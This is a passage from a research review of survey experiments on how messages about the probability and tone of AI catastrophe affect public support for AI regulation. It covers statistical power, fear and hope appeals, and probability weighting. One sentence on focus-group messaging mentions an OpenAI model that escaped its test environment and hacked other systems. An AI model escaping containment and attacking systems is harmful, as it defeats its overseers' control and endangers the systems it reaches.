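n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,760

Detecting a rise from 70% to 73% takes slightly fewer people, about 3,550 per group. Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference between the groups.

Solving the formula for effect size gives the smallest detectable effect for groups of a known size. The table assumes that 70% of the comparison group supports the policy. The last column is for studies that record support on a rating scale instead of as yes or no.

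| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest detectable fall from 70% | On a rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One date with the control group, or with another date | 610 and 610 | 7.6 points | 0.16 standard deviations |
| All three dates together with the control group | 1,830 and 610 | 6.1 points | 0.13 standard deviations |
| A study built to find a 3-point fall | 3,760 and 3,760 | 3.0 points | 0.06 standard deviations |

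If the 2060 forecast had truly lowered support for retraining by 3 points, Menon and Zhang's experiment would have detected the fall only about one time in five. Effects of that size are quite plausible. In the 27-country climate experiment, messages about scientific agreement moved people's own beliefs by 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, which is smaller than any comparison in Menon and Zhang's study would usually detect.

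The null result makes a large effect unlikely, because the experiment would have detected a 10-point difference between two dates about 95% of the time. This is decent evidence against the claim that an early date would transform public opinion on retraining or a basic income.

The combined result, in which concern rose but policy support did not, is also only weak evidence that worry about AI doesn't lead people to want policies. If the texts raised concern by 0.13 standard deviations and half of this increase carried over into policy support, the effect on policy support would be 0.065 standard deviations. A comparison of 1,830 people with 610 would detect an effect of that size only about 28% of the time, so Menon and Zhang would probably have missed it.

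Short descriptions of the study leave this out. A list of talks by the Maxwell School's Baobao Zhang includes one from October 2024 titled "Messaging About Different AI Development Timelines Fails to Change the Public's Policy Preferences". "Did not detectably change" would be more accurate than "fails to change". The headline of the university's news story, that people don't worry about losing jobs to AI, is less accurate still, since the combined treatments did make people more concerned.

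### How to show that an effect is small

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data would be unlikely if the true effect were zero. A study with 20 participants will almost always get a nonsignificant result, which doesn't show that the message had no effect. An equivalence test instead checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter.

Researchers first choose a margin, ideally before they see the data. They might decide that a change of less than 3 points in support for a regulator is too small to matter. They then calculate the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the groups, which is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. If the whole interval lies between −3 and +3 points, they can conclude that any effect is smaller than the margin. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because the procedure uses two one-sided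 tests, one against a fall of 3 points and one against a rise, each at the 5% level.

With 610 people per group and support near 70%, the 90% interval extends about 4.3 points on either side of the observed difference. Even if support in the two groups were equal, the interval would run from −4.3 to +4.3, so no result from groups of this size could have shown that the effect on a yes-or-no question was under 3 points. With a margin of 5 points, the test would pass only if the observed difference were smaller than about 0.7 points.

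Researchers need about 4,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing the test with a 3-point margin when the true effect is zero. But the demobilisation claim concerns only falls in support, so a one-sided test is enough. Researchers then only need to check that the lower end of the interval is above −3, which takes about 2,900 people per group.

The margin is a matter of judgement. A three-point difference would matter a great deal in a close referendum, but probably very little to a legislator who knows that two-thirds of voters already want a regulator. A researcher who wants to report "no effect" can also make that easier by choosing a wide margin after seeing the results, so it helps to register the margin in advance.

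### When support is already high

A study can also miss a real effect because most people already support the policy, which is called a ceiling effect. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, 63% of respondents supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. A message meant to increase support for such bans therefore has only about a third of the public left to persuade.

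Suppose a warning persuades one in ten of the people who don't yet support a policy. If support starts at 30%, it rises by 7 points, and researchers need about 710 people per group to detect the change. If support starts at 70%, it rises by 3 points, and they need about 3,550. If support starts at 90%, it rises by 1 point, and they need about 13,500. A study that starts from 90% support would almost certainly produce a null result unless it were enormous, even though the warning is equally persuasive in all three cases.

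Someone who already chose "strongly support" on a rating scale can't give a higher answer after reading something frightening. Researchers can leave room for higher answers by asking about stricter policies, or policies with drawbacks, such as a pause that would delay new medicines. They should also report how many people in the control group chose the top answer, so readers can see whether ratings could have risen.

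A *fall* would still be visible when support starts high, though. If a reassuring forecast persuades one in ten supporters to abandon a policy, support drops by 7 points when it starts at 70% but by only 3 points when it starts at 30%. Demobilisation should therefore be easier to detect for popular policies, and a ceiling effect is a poor explanation for not finding it.

In Menon and Zhang's experiment, a ceiling effect might explain why the 2026 forecast didn't increase support for retraining, which is easy to support. A ceiling effect is less likely for basic income, which more people oppose, and it can't explain why the 2060 forecast didn't reduce support for either policy.

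### Related experiments, past and planned

Zhang had found similar results before. Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) reports that in three of her experiments, raising awareness of workplace automation neither increased support for policies to prepare workers nor reduced opposition to globalisation. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people who had just learned about automation were no more likely than before to support retraining, one of those policies.

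Several null results are more convincing than one, particularly when the experiments are years apart, but they don't necessarily rule out small effects. Four studies can easily all miss a 3-point change if each is too small to detect it. Combining their estimates would help by giving a narrower interval than any single study's. The experiments share an author and focus on jobs, however, so together they are still mostly evidence about automation and support for workers.

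Samples large enough to settle the question are feasible. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) recruited 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for a preregistered survey experiment on why AI has not become a strongly polarising political issue. With that many people split into just two groups, researchers could usually detect a fall from 70% as small as 2.4 percentage points. Within one country, with a third of the sample, the smallest fall they could usually detect would be about 4.2 points. Each extra treatment group would raise that minimum, which is a reason to test two very different probabilities before testing six.

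Another planned study measures support for AI regulation more directly. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered an experiment with 1,500 participants, and its outcomes include an index of support for AI-specific regulation. One group watches a video on how technology can replace workers, another on how technology can make workers more productive, and a control group on an unrelated idea in economics. The videos vary the argument and give no date or probability. With about 500 people per video, the experiment could usually detect a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations on the index, which makes it slightly less sensitive than Menon and Zhang's comparisons of single dates.

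In the study, a random half of the participants see the phrase "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" before the questions, while the other half see neutral wording. This separates the effect of bringing AI to mind from the effect of the videos. A study of stated probabilities could do something similar by including a group that reads about the danger of catastrophe without a number. Researchers could give the other groups a low or a high probability, each with an early or a late date, to test whether people respond to the chance of a catastrophe, to how soon it might come, or only to the two together.

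## Alarming and hopeful messages about AI catastrophe

Experiments that change the tone or argument of a message about AI catastrophe, but not the probability, can test whether people who feel less alarmed also want less regulation. The most useful one is Roniger's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a survey experiment with 1,200 Americans. People who read a hopeful article were less worried than those who read a frightening one, but their support for an AI regulator was not detectably lower.

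### Fear, hope and a mixture of both

A fear appeal tries to persuade people by emphasizing a danger, and a hope appeal by emphasizing what might avert it. Roniger wrote one article of each kind and a third that moved from fear to hope. All three explained that AI is advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misuses them or they get out of control. A computer assigned each participant to one of the articles or to a control group that got none of them. Roniger describes the articles as differing in emotion and emphasis, not in how probable they made a catastrophe sound.

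Participants then rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article raised ratings the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Among those who read the fearful article, 9% chose the top rating for existential risk, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who chose the lowest rating was a third of the control group's.

Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's level. Average support was highest among those who read the hopeful article, but the differences among the three articles were not significant.

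The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. People who felt afraid after reading were more likely to support a pause, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to. This makes sense if readers see a regulator as the right response when people are getting the problem under control, and a pause as the right response when they aren't.

The hopeful article did not tell readers that AI was safe, which limits what its result can show. Readers still learned that AI might cause a catastrophe, and their risk ratings rose, though less than other readers' did. Compared with no article, it raised both concern and support for a regulator. The comparison with the fearful article is the relevant one for reassurance, because readers of the hopeful article were less concerned but no less supportive of a regulator.

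If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 300 people, and a comparison of two articles would usually detect only a difference of 0.23 standard deviations or more. But the hopeful group's average was, if anything, higher, so with groups of that size, a true loss of support of more than about 0.13 standard deviations is unlikely. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller loss.

Roniger asks readers to interpret the findings cautiously. The study was Roniger's first of this kind and had to fit into one summer. Roniger says it tested too many things without firm hypotheses and that the choice of statistical analysis caused some trouble. The study used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the texts, such as a clumsy paragraph or a memorable example, could have produced part of the result.

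### Why a remedy might make up for lower concern

Roniger explains why the hopeful article did well by pointing to perceived efficacy, the belief that a proposed measure would work. Compared with readers of the fearful article, its readers thought regulation would be more effective and found what they read more credible. But people who felt more afraid also supported a regulator more, so the greater fear aroused by the fearful article roughly offset the hopeful article's advantages in perceived efficacy and credibility.

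A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a reader believes that the chance of catastrophe is *p* and that a regulator would remove a share *e* of it. The regulator then reduces the risk by

*p* × *e*

A frightened reader who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% but thinks a regulator would remove only a tenth of it expects a reduction of 2 percentage points. A calmer reader who puts the risk at 5% but thinks a regulator would halve it expects a reduction of 2.5 points, and so has slightly more reason to want a regulator.

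The model also suggests that if a sceptic's figure of 0.1% persuades the reader, even a perfect regulator could reduce the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points. Few people will make this calculation, and many would think a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction well worth preventing. But a remedy that makes up for a fall in probability from 20% to 5% may not make up for a fall to 0.1%.

The evidence that perceived efficacy affects support is weaker than the evidence that the articles do. Roniger randomized which article people read, but not the beliefs they held afterward. Someone who already wanted a regulator may well say that regulation works, whatever they have just read, so the two answers can be correlated even if neither causes the other. The evidence on fear and credibility has the same weakness.

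To test this explanation properly, researchers would have to randomly assign the remedy as well as the probability. They could give people either a low or a high probability of catastrophe, with or without a paragraph on what a regulator could do about it. If the remedy protects support, the low probability should reduce support less when the paragraph is included. This experiment would be expensive, because showing that a remedy cancels out a 3-point fall requires comparing one difference with another, which takes about 7,300 people in each of the four groups.

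Alarming material might also lower perceived efficacy. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views of it. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, they also gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other severe harms. Afterwards, the 97 who passed a reading test had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing could make AI safe.

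A reader who loses faith in safety testing may see less point in a regulator that requires it, or may want something tougher, such as a pause. Hou and colleagues didn't ask about either policy. The loss of confidence is also less certain than it looks, because participants answered different questions about testing before and after the packet, and the later questions may have prompted gloomier answers on their own. The change in views about AI's effect on society is more believable because that question was the same both times.

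### An article about AI's benefits

A framing experiment in the journal *Science Communication* comes closer to testing reassurance without a remedy. In May 2024 the researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans, matched to the census on age, gender, race, education and region. The control group read a short definition of AI. The other two groups read the same definition and then a mock news article of just over 400 words, on either AI's benefits or its risks. Both articles covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. The article on risks was mostly about nearer and more ordinary harms than extinction. For example, it warned that students might no longer learn to write.

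The table gives the differences from the control group. All the answers are on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect of AI on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Belief that benefits outweigh risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for further development of AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |
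| Belief that scientists should understand the problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

(The published text gives identical figures for the second and third rows, which may be a coincidence or a slip.)

The researchers had predicted that the hopeful article would make people less supportive of regulation. It made them more optimistic about AI and more supportive of developing it, but did not detectably reduce the importance they gave to regulation. People can want more AI and also want the government to regulate it.

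The published figures imply that the study had about a three-in-four chance of detecting a fall as large as the 0.21-point rise from the other article. Not detecting one is reasonable evidence against a fall of that size, but weak evidence against a fall half as large.

The comparison with the control group is flawed, though, because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on their assigned article, and the control group had no article to rush through. After this and an attention check, 1,330 people remained in the control group, 829 in the group that read about benefits and 877 in the group that read about risks. The gap may partly reflect how the computer allocated people, but the treatment groups had certainly lost the kind of hasty readers that the control group kept. If careful readers already support regulation more, the article about benefits could have lowered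 their support to the control group's level. Asking everyone about regulation before they read anything would have shown whether the groups started with equal support.

The article on risks changed people's expectations of AI about four times as much as it changed how important they thought regulation was, though the two scales measure different things.

Length may matter as well. The *Science Communication* article describes an earlier experiment by Bingaman and colleagues (2021), which used a single sentence, sometimes with a picture. Among people who read that AI "could spell the end of humanity", 55% supported developing it, compared with 58% of people who read no such sentence. A figure in a headline is about as brief, so it may have a smaller effect than a 400-word article.

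### Extinction headlines and present harms

If critics are right that extinction warnings distract from present harms, a high stated probability could reduce support for some kinds of regulation while raising it for others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

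Each treatment group saw five headlines with short opening texts on one topic, which was existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content. Everyone in the existential-risk group saw the same five headlines, so the experiments can't separate the effect of any number in them from the effect of the rest of the text.

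The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February study and 0.25 points in the June study. The question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so it combined whether AI will cause harm with whether it could. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem and added separate questions about likelihood and impact in the later studies.

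Their main interest was whether the same headlines made people less concerned about present harms, and there the results varied:

| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first of these effects remained significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would look significant by chance even if no headline had any effect. The fall of 0.42 in May, the only sign of distraction in the table, just missed the significance threshold after adjustment.

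The June study repeated that question with a larger sample. Its 90% confidence interval, calculated from the published *P* value, is roughly −0.13 to +0.35, so a fall as large as May's is very unlikely to have occurred in June. Giving the two studies equal weight produces an average fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. Such a small change hardly suggests that worry about extinction makes people forget about deepfakes.

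In all groups, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as saying that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. This seems a fair summary of what individuals think. Ministers, however, have time for fewer issues than a survey respondent can keep in mind. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the summary leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

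These results are about perceived risk, so they don't show whether the headlines changed support for regulation. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about AI governance and a petition for responsible AI development, but the published article gives no results for either.

### Ranking messages against each other

Communications researchers tend to ask which message works best, and messages about extinction usually do badly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst.

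They used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. On average, each person saw every message three or four times, in different combinations. This method is good at separating messages that would all get 4 out of 5 on an ordinary rating scale.

But Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and did not ask people about their support for a regulator before and after reading, so their test only measures relative persuasiveness. Suppose all six themes raise support for a regulator, from 5 points for existential risk to 10 for the best theme. Existential risk would come last even though it helped. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that building a movement around catastrophic risk could be "counterproductive", but their test cannot show that.

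With only three messages per theme, one bad sentence can also noticeably lower the average. In the mental health theme, a line about AI being a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so poorly that removing it raised the theme's score to about zero. The low ranking of existential risk was fairly consistent across groups of people, though. It was worst or second worst in most groups, and fourth out of six among those aged 18 to 24.

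The messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, although such weapons could also kill a great many people. Trippenbach and colleagues think existential risk is too abstract, since nobody has lived through an AI takeover. They also cite research on how people avoid thinking about death, but acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that this affects how people respond to messages about AI.

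*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* supports the point about abstraction. Tabi Ward and her colleagues had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about an AI risk and rate their concern before and after. Each risk had one version about an individual victim and another that described the scale of the problem in statistics. Both raised concern, but the stories about victims raised it more. The most compelling story was a hypothetical one about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed, so a danger can be vivid even if it hasn't happened yet.

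A probability on its own doesn't describe a victim, so people might respond weakly to low and high figures alike. But Ward's statistics described how widespread a harm was rather than how likely, and the study measured concern, not policy support.

A larger British trial produced a similar ranking. In March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different AI harms and measured how willing they were to act, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100. This doesn't mean that reading about extinction made anyone less willing to act than they were before.

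Campaigners may not have to choose between themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which liberal and conservative men and women reacted to messages as they heard them. The firm found that a case for safety guardrails worked with all four groups when it began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. There was no comparison group, so this finding still needs to be tested in an experiment.

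### Audiences that heard the case for alarm

At the Harvard event in March 2026, people heard a much longer argument than any of these. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. A 35-minute conversation followed, in which the moderator raised counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions. Soares and the moderator also wrote the study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

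Of the roughly 180 people who had chosen to attend, 89 gave answers that could be matched before and after. Of these, 29 gave a higher probability of catastrophe afterwards, 6 gave a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. The average probability rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and *strong* agreement rose from 73% to 85%, a net increase of about 11 people.

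Since there was no control group, some of this rise may come from people who thought a higher answer was expected after an hour of discussion, even though the poll was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and those who left early or lost interest may have been the least convinced.

The survey also doesn't measure policy support. People can call something a global priority without supporting a particular law. For the probability question, attendees were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so they could give a high probability and still expect good regulation to lower it.

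Wilson's pilot study did ask about policy, and most participants said that a short text had made them more supportive of federal regulation. The study also shows why researchers need to check message texts for figures. One of its four texts, on experts' views, said that most of the AI researchers in a survey gave "at least a 5% chance" of extinction or another catastrophe. The same text mentioned a letter from technology leaders calling for a pause, so the 5% figure was not its only alarming content.

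That text scored in between the others for raising concern and support for regulation. A story about gradually losing control to AI scored highest on both, and an explanation of how AI systems take their goals literally scored lowest. With about 25 readers per text, chance could easily explain the differences. The result gives no sign that the 5% figure weakened the message, but a study this small could have detected only a very large effect.

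### Why concern and policy support can move separately

People can become more worried about AI without wanting new rules if they think the existing ones are adequate. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analysed how attitudes were related in survey answers and found that support for legal requirements depended largely on whether people thought current European Union regulation was appropriate. This was not an experiment, but the result is consistent with a reader finishing a frightening article believing that the EU is already dealing with the problem. Another reader might be no more worried than before but want rules after learning that none exist.

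People may also see a danger as their own problem to solve. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared a great deal about AI and jobs but rarely connected the risk to political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that did best in the message test may therefore not produce the most support for a regulator.

Distrust of government can also keep people who worry about AI from supporting regulation. Discussing possible follow-up research, Roniger noted that Republicans saw higher risks from AI than others did but were less supportive of regulating it. A frightening message might make such people more worried without increasing their support for a federal agency. They might prefer to let courts hold companies liable, or to stop the technology altogether.

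This divide may have faded. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an advocacy group's poll of American voters, found negligible differences between the parties. Most of its policy questions set each option against the strongest objection to it, and support for oversight held up when the pollsters changed the wording. That support may also survive a reassuring article, although rewording a question doesn't tell voters that the danger is smaller than they thought.

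Finally, support for one policy can rise while support for another falls. In Roniger's study, readers of the hopeful article supported a regulator at least as strongly as readers of the alarming one, but they were less supportive of a pause. Averaging the two answers into a single index might have shown no difference between the articles. The same could happen in an experiment on stated probabilities if a 5% figure persuades people that AI needs a regulator but not a pause.

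## How probable a catastrophe must be before people want it given priority

Most Americans don't seem to think human extinction is likely enough to be society's top priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that the typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said the chance would have to be about 30% before preventing extinction should come ahead of every other issue. If people applied the same threshold to AI regulation, telling the typical person that the probability is 20% would be no more persuasive than telling them it is 5%, since both are below 30%. But in 2023 most Americans already wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, and few of them expected AI to cause extinction soon. So if there is a probability at which people start to want regulation, it is probably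 well below 30%.

### Possible shapes of the dose-response

Support for a policy might rise by the same amount for every extra percentage point of stated probability. It might instead jump at a threshold, if people ignore any chance below a certain level. Or it might barely change, if the idea of extinction alarms people almost as much at a low probability as at a high one.

In the invented example below, 70% of people support a pause in AI development after reading that the chance of catastrophe is 20%. The table shows support among people who read a lower figure, assuming they believe it.

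| Shape | After reading 20% | After reading 5% | After reading 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 70% | 55% | 50% |
| Threshold at 10% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Threshold at 1% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Nearly flat | 70% | 69% | 68% |

If support rises steadily with the stated probability, most of the loss in support comes between 20% and 5%, and the sceptic's 0.1% lowers it only a little further. If there is instead a threshold at 1%, support is the same at 5% as at 20% and falls only below the threshold. A researcher who tested only 20% and 5% could not tell this threshold from the case where support barely changes with probability, and might wrongly conclude that low figures never matter.

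The shape also determines how large an experiment has to be. Researchers need about 160 people per group to detect the 15-point fall under the steady rise, but about 33,000 per group to detect the 1-point fall under the nearly flat line.

Thresholds presumably differ from person to person. If some people start to support a pause at 2%, others at 8% and others at 15%, average support rises gradually with the stated probability, even though each person switches from no to yes at a single point. Researchers can find these individual thresholds by asking each participant what probability would change their mind, which is roughly what Coleman and colleagues did for priorities.

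### Where the 30% comes from

In July 2022, Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans how likely human extinction was in the next 100 years, from any cause. They also asked how likely it would need to be before reducing the risk became "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median answers were 5% and 30%. Most respondents (71%) set the required probability above their own estimate. In a Chinese sample of 143 people, the medians were 15% and 40%. In two later American samples, the median required probabilities were 20% and 22%.

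These thresholds are less firm than they seem. In the 2022 American sample, 63% also agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. Since 71% had just implied that extinction wasn't likely enough for that, at least a third of the sample contradicted themselves. People can easily agree that humanity's survival comes first when they aren't reminded of anything else that needs money.

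When Coleman and colleagues asked 251 other Americans to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. But the ranks people gave extinction were more spread out than random ranks would have been, so quite a few people must have put it near the top and quite a few near the bottom.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change the thresholds. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half the participants first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Their median threshold for extinction was then 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group. But when they had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and five current issues, such as healthcare, they answered about the same as the control group, averaging 0.64 compared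 with 0.54 on a scale from −3 to +3.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but the experiment supports this only weakly. The share of people whose threshold exceeded their own estimate fell from 75% to 63%, so the estimate met the threshold for only about one more person in eight. Even if each of those people had raised their priority rating by one point, the average would have risen by only 0.12 points, close to the observed 0.10. With 500 people per group, the experiment would usually detect only differences of about 0.26 points or more.

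In another of their experiments, the researchers trained some of 568 Americans in expected value reasoning, which means multiplying the chance of an event by how good or bad it would be. They expected the trained group to give extinction more priority. Instead, the training lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, while priority was nearly the same in the trained group (−0.69) and the control group (−0.68). The 95% confidence interval for the difference in priority runs from about −0.24 to +0.22 points.

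This is useful evidence on the demobilisation claim because randomly assigned training lowered participants' probability estimates, and they then stated how much priority the danger should get. A large fall in priority is unlikely. But the training also taught people that an unlikely danger can deserve attention if the stakes are high enough, which could have offset the effect of the lower estimates. The study also didn't give participants an expert's estimate, and its questions covered extinction from any cause and didn't mention regulation.

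### Why regulation needs a lower probability than top priority

People can support regulating a risk without making it their top priority, because governments can regulate thousands of things at once. Reducing the risk of car crashes came last in the ranking of eight issues, but presumably few of those respondents would want to abolish speed limits or driving tests.

Adding costs to the earlier model, where *p* is the chance of catastrophe and *e* the share of it that a policy removes, makes the difference more precise. Let *L* stand for how bad the catastrophe would be and *C* for what the policy costs, in the same units. The policy is then worth having when *p* × *e* × *L* is greater than *C*, or in other words when

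*p* > *C* ÷ (*e* × *L*)

If a reader thinks a regulator would halve the risk at a cost of 1/2,000 of the catastrophe's harm, the reader's threshold for supporting the regulator is 0.1%. If the reader thinks a pause would also halve the risk but cost 20 times as much, the threshold for the pause is 2%. The reader would support both policies at a stated probability of 5%, but at 0.1% would be undecided about the regulator and oppose the pause. A low stated probability could therefore reduce support for the more expensive policy first.

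To be the top priority, preventing extinction has to be worth more than every other use of the same money and attention, so *C* includes whatever society loses by putting healthcare second. If the effort would halve the risk, a threshold of 30% implies that this loss is 15% as bad as the end of humanity. Hardly anyone would say so if asked directly, which suggests that people don't calculate their thresholds this way. Coleman and colleagues raise the possibility that people feel a stronger duty to relieve suffering that exists now.

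Pessimism about remedies doesn't seem to be the main reason, since 92% of the 2022 American sample thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. People in a later sample rated governments as the most able to do so, at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.9 for companies. Still, some people may think the risk can be reduced in principle but doubt that governments will find the right measures.

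### What people who expect catastrophe want

In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 Americans and estimated that 70% of the public wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so within fifty years. Even if all of that 22% wanted the agency, more than two-thirds of its supporters would consider extinction within fifty years less than moderately likely.

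Some supporters of regulation may have thought that even a slight chance of extinction justified it. Others probably had jobs, scams or privacy in mind, and a low probability of extinction would give them no reason to change sides. The poll is old, though, and people who have come to support regulation since then may have done so because of the recent warnings about extinction. If so, their support could depend more on how probable extinction is.

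In the same poll, people who thought extinction within fifty years more likely were also more likely to support a pause on some AI research. They tended to be more supportive of an agency too, but that association was "not robust". Support for the two policies was more consistently associated with people's general expectations of AI. Those who thought it would do more good than harm were more likely to oppose both.

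*Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a survey of 395 Americans in July 2018, found a similar result for extinction from any cause. The correlation between people's estimates of the risk and the priority they wanted the government to give it was about 0.18 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Differences in estimated risk therefore account for only about 3% of the variation in desired priority.

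The correlation between believed risk and policy views may be weak partly because people's estimates are so rough. In a later report, Rethink Priorities cites a median of about 15% among Americans for the chance that AI alone causes extinction by 2100, three times the median that Coleman and colleagues found for all causes together. The samples and questions differed, but extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. A commenter on the 2018 survey suggested that someone who agrees with experts on a one-in-a-million risk might still type "1%" because it feels like the bottom of the scale. Answers like that weaken any correlation, so the true one could be stronger than 0.18.

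As with any poll, the correlation could also be partly spurious. Someone who already favours a pause may give a high probability to justify it, and would still favour it after reading a lower estimate.

Support for preventing a catastrophe does not necessarily rise when more people expect one. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of people who believe that the world will end soon. The content of their beliefs helped predict whether they wanted to prevent or ignore dangers such as climate change and AI. For example, someone who expects the end because of a prophecy might put the chance of extinction at 90% and see no point in regulation.

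Even if the 2018 correlation were entirely causal, it would imply only a very small effect. Respondents' average estimate for the next 100 years was 16%, with a standard deviation of 23 points. If people who read "5%" move a fifth of the way towards it, as in the averaging model used earlier, the average estimate falls by 2.2 points, or about 0.1 standard deviations. Multiplying that by the correlation of 0.18 gives a fall in desired priority of less than 0.02 standard deviations. An experiment would need more than 50,000 people per group to detect that. Even if the true effect were several times larger, it could still be too small on average to matter politically.

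ORI's *The End of the World*, a research project that began in May 2025, may produce better evidence. It combines nationally representative surveys on human extinction with experiments, some of which test risk messages.

### How much weight people give to a small probability

Readers who accept a figure may still not respond to it in proportion. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options, people act as if each probability had been replaced with a *decision weight*. According to *Exaggerated Risk*, they overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. The formula in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of the theory is

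π(p) = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Here π(p) is the decision weight for probability p, and γ controls how far the weights depart from the probabilities. If γ is 1, the two are equal. Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for losses was 0.69, which gives these weights:

| Stated probability | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 8.4 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 11.1% | 2.2 |
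| 20% | 25.7% | 1.3 |

When the stated probability of catastrophe drops to a quarter of its value, from 20% to 5%, its weight drops only to 43% of what it was. When the probability becomes 50 times smaller, falling from 5% to 0.1%, the weight becomes 13 times smaller. In this model, low figures still reassure people, but less than they would if weight fell in proportion to probability.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ from choices between gambles for money, so it may not apply to human extinction. The weight for 0.1% is the least reliable, because experiments of this kind rarely use such small chances.

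The legal scholar Cass Sunstein expects people to be even less sensitive to probability when they are frightened. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argues that strong emotions make people focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. He worries that people will demand extensive regulation of very unlikely dangers, the opposite of demobilisation. If he is right about extinction, support for AI regulation should be nearly the same whether the stated probability is 20%, 5% or 0.1%.

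Sunstein thinks people pay more attention to probability once they can see the downsides of neglecting it. Survey questions about an AI regulator usually don't include any downsides, so support may stay high whatever the stated probability of catastrophe. Answers to a question about a pause that would delay new medicines might depend much more on that probability.

Researchers could distinguish probability neglect from ordinary probability weighting by telling people the risk of catastrophe is either 5% or 0.1%, and describing the catastrophe either dryly or vividly. Sunstein and Zeckhauser point out that prospect theory gives no reason to expect the ratio between two decision weights to change much with how a risk is described. If the vivid description shrinks the gap in support between the two probabilities, fear is making people pay less attention to the probability. Researchers would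 have to check that the gap didn't shrink only because support was already too high to rise further.

### What people pay to avoid unlikely losses

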